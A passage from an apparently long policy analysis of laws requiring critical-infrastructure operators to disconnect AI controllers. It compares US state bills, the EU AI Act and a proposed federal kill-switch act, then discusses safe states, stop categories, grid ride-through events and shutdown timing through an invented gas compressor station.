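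The act doesn't define that phrase, as MultiState noted. Colorado's 2024 AI act used it for decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. Raising a compressor's speed by one per cent is not consequential in that sense, although the controller's decisions over a day determine whether gas arrives. The owner could also claim the exclusion for a "narrow procedural task". The hired agent might fall under another exclusion, for technology that communicates in natural language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate "other content", provided an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. Such policies are standard for commercial models. A court might well decide that this exclusion doesn't apply because an agent running a compressor isn't there to provide content, but the wording leaves room to argue that it does.

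The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) is better targeted. It lists natural gas compressor stations by name and covers systems that control a critical facility's operations, or are a substantial factor in controlling them, but only if they do so "without contemporaneous human oversight". The dispatcher watches the station remotely, along with the rest of the line. If that counts as oversight, neither controller is covered, even though the dispatcher might not notice a bad target for several minutes. The bill also copies Montana's exclusion for natural-language technology. The drafters could have closed this gap by repeating a condition from the preceding paragraph, which excludes cybersecurity and database software only for products that "do not autonomously control physical infrastructure".

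By contrast, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The guidelines also treat linked components, including AI agents, as one system, so the owner couldn't treat the hired model as separate from the software that passes its targets to the PLC.

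For gas supply, the EU's test is whether the AI is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, narrowed the term to a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Under its recitals, the provider's intended purpose determines whether there is a safety function. An owner who trains a controller for its own station is also its provider, so the controller has no safety function if the owner writes down that its purpose is to save fuel.

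Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A bad target from the learned controller can damage the compressor or raise the pressure too far, but the owner would say that the SIS removes the danger. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, gives this some support, because it places a maintenance tool for gas pipelines out of scope partly on the grounds that the existing safety systems continue to work independently. But that tool only predicts when equipment needs attention, whereas the learned controller operates the equipment. An AI that adjusts traffic lights is a closer comparison, and the Commission puts it in scope.

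The Commission's examples for electricity are harder to follow. They class a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdown procedures as high-risk, even if it can't open a breaker, but not a tool that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that the operator can switch loads. Going by these examples, the EU could regulate a tool that only advises and leave out a controller that sets the speed of a compressor.

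Two identical stations could also have different duties if they have different owners. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the draft guidelines cover a system only if a government has designated its deployer as a "critical entity" under a separate directive.

If the owner used the general model for a high-risk purpose its developer hadn't intended, the owner would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The developer would normally have to help with documentation and access, but under the amended Article 25 it is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

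The AI Kill Switch Act sets thresholds of $100 million in computing and $500 million in yearly revenue. The July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives values the computing at market prices, counts the revenue of affiliates, and requires the company to offer the technology to third parties. The owner's small network meets none of these criteria, and its computing cost is one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The hired model probably meets them all, but the duty would then fall on its developer, and the station's owner would still have no duty.

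The duty would not cover two other arrangements. A software firm might build a large model into a product for pipeline companies and earn $50 million a year from it, which is too little to qualify. Or the owner might download a large model with public weights and run it on the station's server. The model would be large enough to qualify, but the owner doesn't offer it to anyone else, and the developer can't stop a copy running on someone else's machine. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make weights available, so a later rule could address the second case.

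| Text | Owner's small controller | General model hired as an agent | Recloser or automatic valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1011, as introduced | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the committee's reading |
| SB 1011, May 2026 | Yes; the commission decides on human review | Yes; the commission decides on human review | Disputed |
| SB 833 | Only if a state agency runs the station | Only if a state agency runs the station | Probably not |
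| Montana, in force | Arguable | Arguable; may be exempt as a natural-language tool | No |
| Virginia HB 1521 | Yes, unless remote monitoring counts as oversight | Arguable; may be exempt as a natural-language tool | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Unclear; depends on purpose, danger and the operator's status | Unclear; depends on purpose, danger and the operator's status | No, if it follows fixed rules |
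| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 draft | No | Yes, but the duty is the developer's | No |

### Technology, size or control

Montana's definition starts from the technology. The best reason to do so is that a learned controller, unlike conventional equipment, has no rule that one engineer wrote and another can check. Requiring machine learning also settles whether the recloser is covered, and an inspector can usually find out how software was made. But ERCOT's battery forecasts also come from machine learning, and they can't operate equipment. A law based only on the technology would impose the same duty on a forecast as on a compressor controller.

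The Kill Switch Act selects systems by model size and revenue. This rule is easy to administer because only a few companies are large enough and accountants can check the figures. It also addresses a danger that no single plant can manage. One hosted model could control hundreds of stations, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once, and only the developer can stop the model at its source. That justifies a duty on developers, but plants need a duty too, because the cost of training a model doesn't indicate what it is connected to. A $100 million model that drafts shift reports is less dangerous than a $10,000 one that controls a compressor. If computing gets cheaper, the market price of the computing needed to train a model of a given size could also fall below the $100 million threshold.

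A law could instead cover any learned controller that has control authority over a hazard, meaning that a wrong command from it could injure people, damage the plant or cut off supply. This definition covers both the small network and the hired agent, leaves out forecasts, and ties the duty to the control authority that a shutdown has to remove. California's April draft came closest to it. However, somebody has to trace the controller's connections and judge the hazard at each plant, which is harder than checking an invoice. A chemical company will already have studied its hazards in detail, but a small water utility may need help.

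That definition needs the word "learned" because without it the duty would also cover reclosers and safety instrumented systems, which have control authority over hazards too. Some learned systems are themselves protective, such as the wildfire models that can de-energise a power line. Whether to include them depends on what the duty requires. Requiring approval of each output would defeat their purpose, but requiring that the utility be able to disconnect the model and fall back on conventional protection would not. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications specifically criticised the bill's approval and staging rules. It did not single out the separate requirement that qualified staff be able to override any automated decision system, though that also applied to reclosers. Utilities already switch off automatic reclosing when crews are working on a line.

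An owner could still try to avoid the duty by having a person approve each target and claiming that the controller only gives advice. The reviewer conditions that California deleted in May would make a good test of that claim. If the reviewer lacks the time, the information or the freedom to refuse, the controller has control authority in practice. A dispatcher who must approve 1,440 pairs of targets a day while also running the rest of the pipeline does not have time to review them properly.

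## What is a safe state for a plant or a grid?

The EU's AI Act calls for a safe state but does not define the term. IEC 61511-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for designing safety instrumented systems in process plants, defines it as the "state of the process when safety is achieved" (IEC, 2003).

That definition is circular on its own, but it becomes useful because the standard also requires designers to define a safe state for each safety function, meaning an action against one specific hazardous event. A plant therefore has many safe states, and they can conflict. The invented compressor station shows how much they differ.

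| Hazard at the station | Safe state | How the station gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet pressure too high | Compressor stopped, station closed off from the pipeline | The SIS trips the station |
| Gas leak in the compressor building | Stopped, closed off and emptied of gas | The SIS trips the station and opens vent valves |
| Compressor close to surge | Running, with more gas passing through it | The PLC opens the recycle valve |
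| Learned controller sends bad targets | Running on targets from somewhere else | The dispatcher turns the selector |
| Customers downstream running short of gas | Running | The station carries on, or restarts |

The compressor stops in only two of the five rows. When the learned controller sets bad targets, which is the reason to have a shutdown law, the station is usually safest if it keeps running without that controller. It has to trip only if the fallback can't keep the pressures within limits.

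The IEC notes that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. A hot furnace, for example, may need to cool over many hours because cooling too fast can crack its lining. Some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process.

### When the power fails

The simplest way to reach a safe state is to use equipment that defaults to it. Many industrial valves use compressed air to hold a spring under tension. If the air or the electrical signal fails, the spring moves the valve in the direction the designer chose.

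A fuel valve on a burner normally fails closed, because an unsupervised flame is dangerous. A cooling-water valve normally fails open. So does the recycle valve at the compressor station, because opening it protects the compressor from surge. Other valves have no spring and stay where they are when they fail. This suits a large water main, where a valve that slams shut can send a pressure wave down the pipe and burst it.

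Engineers call a design fail-safe if its likely faults, such as a power cut or a broken wire, take the equipment to its safe state without any further action. In a de-energise-to-trip design, for example, the SIS sends a continuous current that holds the shutoff valves open, and it trips the station by cutting that current. A broken wire also cuts the current and trips the station. Because this design means the station will sometimes stop unnecessarily, IEC requires designers to state the highest rate of false trips they will accept.

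Some safe actions need power, such as starting a fire pump or injecting an inhibitor to slow a runaway chemical reaction. For these, engineers use energise-to-trip, in which the SIS sends power to trigger the action. A broken wire then has no immediate effect, so the fault may go unnoticed until the action is needed. IEC therefore requires circuit monitoring, a backup supply such as a battery, and detection of lost power for any part that does not fail to its safe state. According to *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, the hazard analysis determines which design a plant needs, because engineers must identify the action that makes the process safe before they choose the wiring.

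The designer of an AI disconnect faces the same choice. The PLC could accept the learned controller's targets only while it receives a continuous permission signal from the selector, so that the fallback controller takes over if the cable is cut. Or the PLC could follow the learned controller until it receives a message to stop, which would leave the learned controller in charge if the cable is cut. The permission signal is the better choice wherever the fallback can run the station, although it will cause some unnecessary handovers. A law that requires only the ability to disconnect, as Montana's first draft did, allows either design.

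### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders have a more exact vocabulary for stopping. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, describes as follows:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors and other actuators immediately, and the machine stops however it can.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the controls bring the machine to a stop, then removes it.
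- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A risk assessment decides which stop category a machine needs. Category 0 is not always the safest, because a heavy saw blade keeps turning after it loses power and may stop sooner if the motor brakes it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people out of the machine's working area while it coasts. Category 2 suits a pause, but *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for stopping in the event of danger and accepts Categories 0 and 1.

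At the compressor station, a category 0 stop would cut the drive's power and let the compressor spin down. As it slows, it can no longer push gas against the outlet pressure, so it may surge unless the recycle valve opens quickly. In a category 1 stop, the PLC would open the recycle valve, lower the speed in steps and only then cut the power. A category 2 stop would leave the drive ready to start again, which is convenient when demand dips for ten minutes but poorly suited to a faulty learned controller, because a new target could restart the compressor.

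Any of the three stop categories would meet the EU's requirement that a system "come to a halt in a safe state". The categories also describe only the machine, and a compressor that completes a category 1 stop correctly still leaves its pipeline without compression.

Two other rules from the process standard would also suit an AI disconnect. IEC requires a process to stay in its safe state until someone starts a reset. It also requires that operators have a manual way to stop the process, such as a push button, that operates the valves without going through the safety system's logic. The plant's own safety specification can make exceptions to either rule. For the selector, the reset rule would prevent the learned controller from regaining control just because its server had restarted.

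### Processes that can't simply stop

No category of stop is enough to make a nuclear reactor safe. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive atoms that fission has left in the fuel continue to decay and give off heat. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 per cent of the reactor's full output and falls to between 1 and 1.5 per cent after an hour and about half a per cent after a day. For a large reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat in operation, that is about 180 MW just after shutdown and 15 MW the next day. This heat can melt the fuel if nothing carries it away.

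At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three reactors then in operation shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. The cooling failed, and all three cores melted over the following days even though the shutdown had worked.

A plant like this needs fail-operational design, in which a function continues after a fault, usually because a duplicate takes over. Ordinary process plants use this idea too. If a safety system has enough duplication to tolerate one dangerous fault, the IEC standard lets the plant keep running safely while someone repairs the faulty part. If the repair takes longer than the designers assumed, the plant must go to its safe state. According to the standard, safety functions that must control a process continuously are rare in the process industries, and engineers should treat them as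 special cases.

Most chemical plants and pipelines can therefore stop in an emergency, even if stopping is expensive. But a learned controller might run something that can't stop, such as the cooling of a vessel during a heat-producing reaction. Disconnecting the controller would then be dangerous unless another took over at once.

### Safe for one site, dangerous for the grid

IEC also requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur together. One of its examples is several vessels releasing gas into the same flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas. Each release protects its own vessel, but together they can overload the flare. Power grids have this problem on a much larger scale, and no single designer is responsible for all the equipment.

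Generators must supply what customers draw at every moment. If generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops below its normal value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand disappears, the frequency rises. Voltage varies from place to place and depends heavily on reactive power, a back-and-forth exchange of energy that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. A fault, such as a short circuit through smoke, also lowers the voltage over a wide area until breakers isolate the line.

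Such a fault occurred in southern California on 16 August 2016, when the Blue Cut fire reached a group of major transmission lines. The official investigation is the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for most of the continent's grid. At 11:45 a.m. a 500 kV line short-circuited. Breakers cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, but the grid still lost 1,178 MW of solar power. The solar plants' inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, had stopped supplying power in response to the fault, even though it had not cut off any of the plants.

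About 700 MW of the loss came from a measurement error. The fault distorted the voltage wave, and some inverters, which estimated frequency almost instantaneously, calculated a value below 57 hertz, although the western grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Their settings made them trip within 10 milliseconds at that level and wait about five minutes before returning. About 450 MW more stayed connected but paused output because the voltage had dropped below 90 per cent of normal, and took about two minutes to recover. The grid coped, but NERC and its partners calculated that a single fault could push about 7,200 MW of inverters below the same voltage threshold.

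On 10 July 2024, the grid in Virginia lost customers instead of generators. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line at about 7 p.m. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, as it should, since most faults are temporary. This one was permanent, so the attempts produced six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres switched themselves to backup power, which took about 1,500 MW of load off the grid.

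Many data centres switch to backup power after a set number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute, and stay on it until a person reconnects them to the grid. In one evening incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of data-centre load immediately left the grid and stayed off for hours. Grid frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, and operators had to switch equipment out of service to bring the voltage back down. A data centre's owner would have considered the response a success, since the backup systems worked as intended.

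The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which runs the grid there and in a dozen other states, lost about 3,800 MW of load, the largest such event in its history. When the first data centres, about 2,970 MW of load, dropped off the grid, the voltage rose enough to make a second group drop off too. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effects on reliability. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a PJM presentation (Wharton, 2026), attributes the event to how the data centres' equipment responds to voltage dips.

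### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a series of disconnections ended in a total blackout in Spain and Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence established by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. Voltage was already rising across Spain when 355 MW of generation near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more in several provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had also disconnected. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power, for as long as 16 hours in parts of Spain.

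The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage at the remaining plants and triggered the protection at more of them. Automatic schemes disconnected customers as designed, but those schemes are meant to correct a shortage of generation. They could not stop the voltage from rising, and disconnecting load tends to raise it further.

According to POWER Magazine, Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, which left almost no margin. Some plants had set their protection to disconnect them at even lower voltages. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements, and that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips it examined. Early disconnection was one of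 several causes. The panel also blamed weak voltage control by conventional power stations, as well as equipment that operators had to switch by hand.

### From "disconnect" to "stay connected"

Grid engineers respond to such events by requiring ride-through, which means staying connected during a disturbance as long as voltage and frequency remain within stated limits for stated times. The low-frequency limits in force in western North America at the time of the Blue Cut fire show how exact such a rule can be.

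| Frequency | How long a generator's protection had to wait before tripping |
|---|---|
| Above 59.4 Hz | No trip allowed |
| 59.4 Hz or lower | 180 seconds |
| 58.4 Hz or lower | 30 seconds |
| 57.8 Hz or lower | 7.5 seconds |
| 57.3 Hz or lower | 0.75 seconds |
| 57.0 Hz or lower | No wait |

The last row caused the trouble in 2016. The standard's table had the words "instantaneous trip" there, and inverter manufacturers read them as an instruction, when the row only marked the point beyond which a generator may disconnect at once to protect itself. NERC's investigators recommended rewording the standard to make clear that this was a "may-trip" area, not a "must-trip" one. A shutdown law could be misread in the same way. If it lists conditions under which a deployer may disconnect an AI, some engineers will build a system that disconnects it whenever those conditions occur.

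IEEE 1547, a 2003 standard for small generators on local lines, made the confusion worse. It favoured quick disconnection, partly so that generators would not keep a line live after the utility had switched it off. The US electrical code required solar developers to use inverters certified under tests based on that standard, so developers of large solar plants had to install equipment whose certified behaviour conflicted with NERC's ride-through rule. A 2014 amendment to IEEE 1547 allowed small generators to ride through disturbances, and a full revision in 2018 required them to.

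Correcting installed equipment is slow. One manufacturer told NERC's investigators that 40 per cent of its inverters in service would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. In March 2024, eight years after the Blue Cut fire, the western grid still lost 1,046 MW of solar and wind power after a single fault, according to *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* by WECC, the region's reliability organisation. Hardware also limits what a rule can require. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali and Davis, 2026) describes a draft exception to a newer ride-through standard for plants connected through certain direct-current links, because the parts that absorb surplus energy during a disturbance can withstand only a limited amount of heat.

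Data centres are now going through the same change. Texas has had ride-through requirements for large loads since August 2026. In July, federal regulators ordered NERC to write standards for computing loads, but PJM does not expect minimum ride-through limits until 2027. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the proposed rules would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the regulators in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

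### A clock downstream

Gas systems react more slowly than grids, but a trip there also has effects outside the site. After the safety instrumented system stops the compressor station, customers downstream keep drawing gas from the pipe, and the pressure begins to fall.

Suppose the pipe holds 600,000 cubic metres that customers can use before the pressure drops below the minimum. They draw 300,000 cubic metres an hour, and other sources supply 100,000. The pipe therefore loses 200,000 an hour, and the dispatcher has three hours to restart the station or find more gas. On a cold evening it might be one hour. If time runs out, the gas-fired power station will probably have to shut down, reducing the electricity supply. If the pressure also fails in a town's network, flames go out, and the gas company has to visit every building to close the valves before it can safely restore supply.

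The trip is still right when the pressure is too high, because a burst pipe can kill people within seconds. But it should not be the routine response to a fault in the learned controller. If an engineer sets the station to trip whenever the AI stops responding, a fault that may pose only a minor hazard will cause a shortage that begins within hours.

### One order, hundreds of sites

A hosted model could turn this into a regional problem. For example, 300 battery sites, each supplying 10 MW to the grid during the evening peak, might take their targets from the same commercial model. The developer might then receive an emergency order of the kind the AI Kill Switch Act would allow, and stop inference. If each site stopped by default when it no longer received targets, the grid would lose 3,000 MW almost at once, about two and a half times the loss in the Blue Cut event.

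Grid operators keep enough generation in reserve to cover the most severe single loss they plan for. An operator that counts the batteries as 300 separate risks of 10 MW won't have enough reserve to cover losing them all at once. In the four grid events, identical settings were enough to make separately owned equipment respond in the same way at the same time, and no learned controller was involved. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong, but the campuses tripped together because companies had copied the same designs from one to the next.

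The better remedy is to make the handover harmless, so that the shutdown order can reach all 300 sites at once. Each battery would hold its present output when the targets stop arriving, and a local controller would then change it gradually. Staggering the shutdown would also give operators time to bring up other generation, but at ten sites a minute it would take half an hour. If the model is malfunctioning or under an attacker's control, the last sites would remain exposed until then.

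Even these fallbacks need to be coordinated across sites. If every site moves to the same default output after the same three minutes, the grid still takes the 3,000 MW jolt, only three minutes later. Different delays and slow ramps would spread it out. Reconnection needs the same care. NERC warns that large blocks of load create problems of their own when they return in an uncontrolled way.

No single owner can manage a simultaneous shutdown, because each knows about only one site or a few. The developer knows how many customers use the model, and the grid operator knows how much sudden change the grid can absorb. A duty to plan for simultaneous shutdown therefore has to bind the developer and require it to tell grid and pipeline operators the number of customers before any order arrives. The July draft of the Kill Switch Act contains no such duty.

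### What a law can fix

A statute can't prescribe the safe state itself, because the right action depends on the equipment. A rule to close all valves would suit the station's shutoff valves but not its recycle valve, and a rule to stop all machines would be wrong for a cooling pump. The site's engineers therefore have to set the valve positions, the stop category, the order of steps and the pressure limits.

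Before a learned controller gets control authority, the law can require the deployer to name in writing the safe state for each hazard the controller could cause, and to specify whether the process stops or keeps running. The document would also have to state what the equipment does if it loses power, the network or the developer's service. The law can also require that a disconnected controller stay disconnected until a person restores it. These duties suit both water works and chemical plants, and the law can impose them without setting numerical limits.

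General rules should set numerical limits when many sites share the quantity being measured. Every generator on a grid experiences nearly the same frequency, so a regulator can set one table of limits for all of them. It must do so because separately chosen limits caused the mass disconnections. General rules should also limit the total capacity that one order may remove from a grid at once. A legislature would do better to leave these figures to a technical regulator, who can revise them. It would also do well to require someone to check the settings, since some plants in Spain disconnected below the limits set for them.

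The resulting entry for the compressor station would specify that, with the learned controller disconnected, the compressor keeps running, the PLC sets its speed from the default table and keeps operating the recycle valve, and the SIS still trips the station if the outlet pressure exceeds its limit. An inspector could check each of these conditions in the control room.

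## When must the shutdown act, and how fast?

Montana's first draft gave a plant a "reasonable amount of time" to disconnect its AI. The physics of the plant sets the deadline, so an engineer can replace that phrase with a number. To do this, the engineer compares the time between a warning sign and harm with the time the shutdown takes to work.

### How much time is there?

The standard term for the deadline is process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act.

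Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a simple division:

time available = (harmful value − value at the alarm or trip) ÷ rate of change

They then check the answer in a simulation of the plant, because real pressures and temperatures seldom change at a steady rate.

Suppose the compressor station's outlet pressure is normally 70 bar and the pipe is safe up to 80. These and all later figures for the station are invented. A fault makes the pressure rise by 0.5 bar per second, so it will reach 80 in 20 seconds. The SIS can't use all of that time, because its trip limit has to be some way above the normal pressure, or the station would trip constantly. If the limit is 73 bar, the pressure takes 6 seconds to get there, which leaves 14 seconds for the shutdown.

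Engineers often confuse the 20 seconds with the 14. A member of the IEC 61511 committee said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that the official definition only partly helps in deciding how fast equipment must respond. The committee has therefore drafted a new term, "maximum equipment response time", for the next edition. A law that required shutdown "within the process safety time" would leave 6 seconds in dispute at this station.

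### The response budget

Once the pressure reaches 73 bar, the sensor has to detect it, the logic has to trigger the shutdown, and the shutoff valves have to close. If these steps take 0.5, 0.2 and 6 seconds, the total is 6.7 seconds. The valves finish closing when the pressure is a little over 76 bar, with 7.3 seconds to spare.

The spare time allows for equipment slowing down, as when deposits make valves stick and delay sensors. A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the time available, and 6.7 seconds just meets it. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the type of equipment and its years in service. He proposes estimating how much each part will slow per year and checking that the total response time will still fit within the time available at the end of the equipment's service life.

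For valves and sensors in clean gas, Dearden suggests adding 2 per cent a year, which would bring the station's response to about 8.1 seconds after ten years. For equipment prone to fouling, he suggests 7 per cent a year, compounded, which would bring it to about 13.3 seconds, still within the 14-second budget. But if the sensor also reads half a bar low, the trip starts a second late and the valves close after the 14 seconds are up. Dearden offers these percentages "for want of anything better", so the owner should time the real valves at each test and compare the result with the budget.

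The invented station also responds fairly quickly. A case study in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade magazine, gives a response time of 15 to 60 seconds for one safety function. If the station's equipment were that slow, it would need faster valves or a way to limit how quickly the pressure can rise.

A person would be too slow to trigger the trip in the time available. After an alarm at 73 bar, the dispatcher would have about 7 seconds to notice it, understand it and act.

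### How long does a person need?

If the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per minute instead, the station has 20 minutes, and a trained dispatcher may be enough. Published guidance sets the minimum time for relying on a human response at roughly 20 minutes or more.

| Source of the figure | Time to allow for a person |
|---|---|
| EEMUA 191, an alarm-management guide, as reported by Akintoye and Harrow | At least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that safety depends on |
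| exida, a safety consultancy | More than 20 minutes |
| ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator | About 30 minutes |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | For example, 30 minutes in the control room or 60 out in the plant |

Even then, people are not very reliable. exida's *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer* gives an operator a 90 per cent chance of success, provided the operator is trained, sees clear indications and is always watching the process. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives one failure in ten demands as typical and one in a hundred as the best a plant can claim.

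The nuclear figure has the fullest explanation. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. This is a design principle based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when many alarms sound together and nobody yet understands the situation. ONR acknowledges that the number is not based on a systematic analysis of operators' response times. ONR is revising the principles that contain the rule, and its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

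A compressor station is much simpler than a reactor, and ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. Its example is a crane driver, who is already at the controls, faces only a few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane. A technician standing beside the selector, with one clear alarm and one instruction, would be in a similar position. The dispatcher has a harder task, because they are watching a whole pipeline and the same alarm could have several causes. If the dispatcher also has to phone a technician, the time budget must include the call, the technician's walk to the selector and the action.

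Twenty minutes is therefore a borderline case. The alarm can't sound at the normal pressure of 70 bar, and an alarm at 71 bar leaves only 18 minutes. Many faults develop far faster. Akintoye and Harrow studied three at a chemical plant: overheated gas leaving a compressor, rising pressure in a column and a falling liquid level in its base. All three developed much too fast for an operator's response to count as protection.

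In the Iberian blackout, only 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. Spain had devices called shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but operators connected them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

Disconnecting the AI has an earlier deadline than the trip, because the handover to the fallback controller is most useful if it prevents the trip, which would cut off the gas supply. If the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per minute, it reaches the trip limit of 73 bar after 6 minutes. None of the guidance supports relying on a dispatcher to diagnose a bad target in that time, so the owner should automate the handover as well. The PLC could switch to the fallback controller at 71.5 bar, with the SIS still set to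 trip at 73. If the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second, the handover will probably come too late to prevent the trip, and the trip will protect the pipe.

### When does the clock start?

US pipeline law already sets a shutdown deadline in minutes. Louisiana Administrative Code's *Transmission Lines*, which adopts the federal rule for gas pipelines, requires operators to close certain valves "as soon as practicable but within 30 minutes of rupture identification". The 30 minutes begin when the operator identifies the rupture, so an operator who takes 40 minutes to recognise one still has up to 30 more to close the valves.

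The federal regulator had proposed a ten-minute limit for identifying a rupture, separate from a 40-minute limit for responding to it. INGAA, which represents gas pipeline companies, argued that the 40-minute limit was enough and asked the regulator to drop the other. For pipelines that carry liquids, the regulator had also proposed a numerical definition of a rupture, based mainly on an unplanned change in flow, or a loss of pressure, of at least 10 per cent within 15 minutes. GPA Midstream (2020) and other trade associations wanted each operator to set its own criteria in written procedures. This was a reasonable request, since a change that indicates a rupture on one pipeline may be routine on another. But if the operator chooses the criteria and the time limit starts only when the operator decides they are met, an inspector will find it hard to prove that a response was late.

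Nuclear regulators also differ on when to start counting. ONR counts its 30 minutes from when the control room receives a signal that the safety system is needed, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that caused the problem.

A shutdown law could require the deployer to name, for each hazard the controller could cause, a trigger that instruments can record, and to time the shutdown from that trigger. The deployer would then show that, in the worst credible case and with an allowance for wear, the handover or trip finishes before harm occurs. If the plan relies on a person, the law could require at least 20 minutes for that person to respond, and a timed drill. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, expects such timed demonstrations for manual actions that a plant relies on during a fire. An inspector would have to check the sensor, the alarm, the person's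 response and the device the person operates, because HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats them as parts of one function.

### Deadlines in grid rules

Power grids have a shutdown whose triggers and delays are already mandatory. When generation falls short and the frequency drops too far, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers until the remaining generation is enough. This is underfrequency load shedding, and it happens without an order from anyone. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, in the version for the northeastern part of the continent, sets these figures for utilities with a peak load of 100 MW or more on the main eastern grid:

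| Stage | Frequency threshold | Total time to disconnect | Share of the utility's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 Hz | 0.30 seconds | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 2 | 59.3 Hz | 0.30 seconds | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 3 | 59.1 Hz | 0.30 seconds | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 4 | 58.9 Hz | 0.30 seconds | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 5 | 59.5 Hz | 10 seconds | 2 to 3% |

The standard measures response time from the moment the frequency crosses the threshold, and the total includes the relay, any communication and the opening of the breaker. Testers must use a frequency that falls by 0.2 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency takes one second to fall from one threshold to the next, so a response of 0.3 seconds leaves 0.7 seconds for the first cut to take effect before the second begins. The fifth stage deals with a frequency that settles just below 59.5 Hz and doesn't recover.

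The relays must also wait at least 0.1 seconds before acting. A short delay allows time for false readings to pass, like the one that tripped inverters during the Blue Cut fire.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires load shedding in continental Europe to start at 49 Hz with 5 per cent of national load. It must reach 45 per cent by 48 Hz, in at least six steps.

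These numbers are subject to a general performance requirement. NERC's continent-wide standard requires each region's scheme to cope in simulation when generation falls up to 25 per cent short of demand. Planners must reassess the design at least every five years. If part of the grid breaks away and its frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, they must review the scheme's performance within a year. A shutdown law could likewise specify both a required result and technical settings.

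### What should set off the shutdown?

Grid frequency is a good trigger for load shedding because it shows directly whether generation matches demand. No single measurement shows as directly whether a learned controller is working, because the controller can fail in several ways.

| Trigger | Example at the station | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Outlet pressure passes 73 bar | Harm that no sensor measures, or that develops within the limits | A faulty sensor |
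| Unfamiliar conditions | Gas colder than any in the training records | Bad targets in familiar conditions | A cold night that the controller handles well |
| Lost communication | No new targets for three minutes | Bad targets that arrive on time | A brief network fault |
| Human command | The dispatcher turns the selector | Anything too fast or too subtle for a person to notice | A misread screen |
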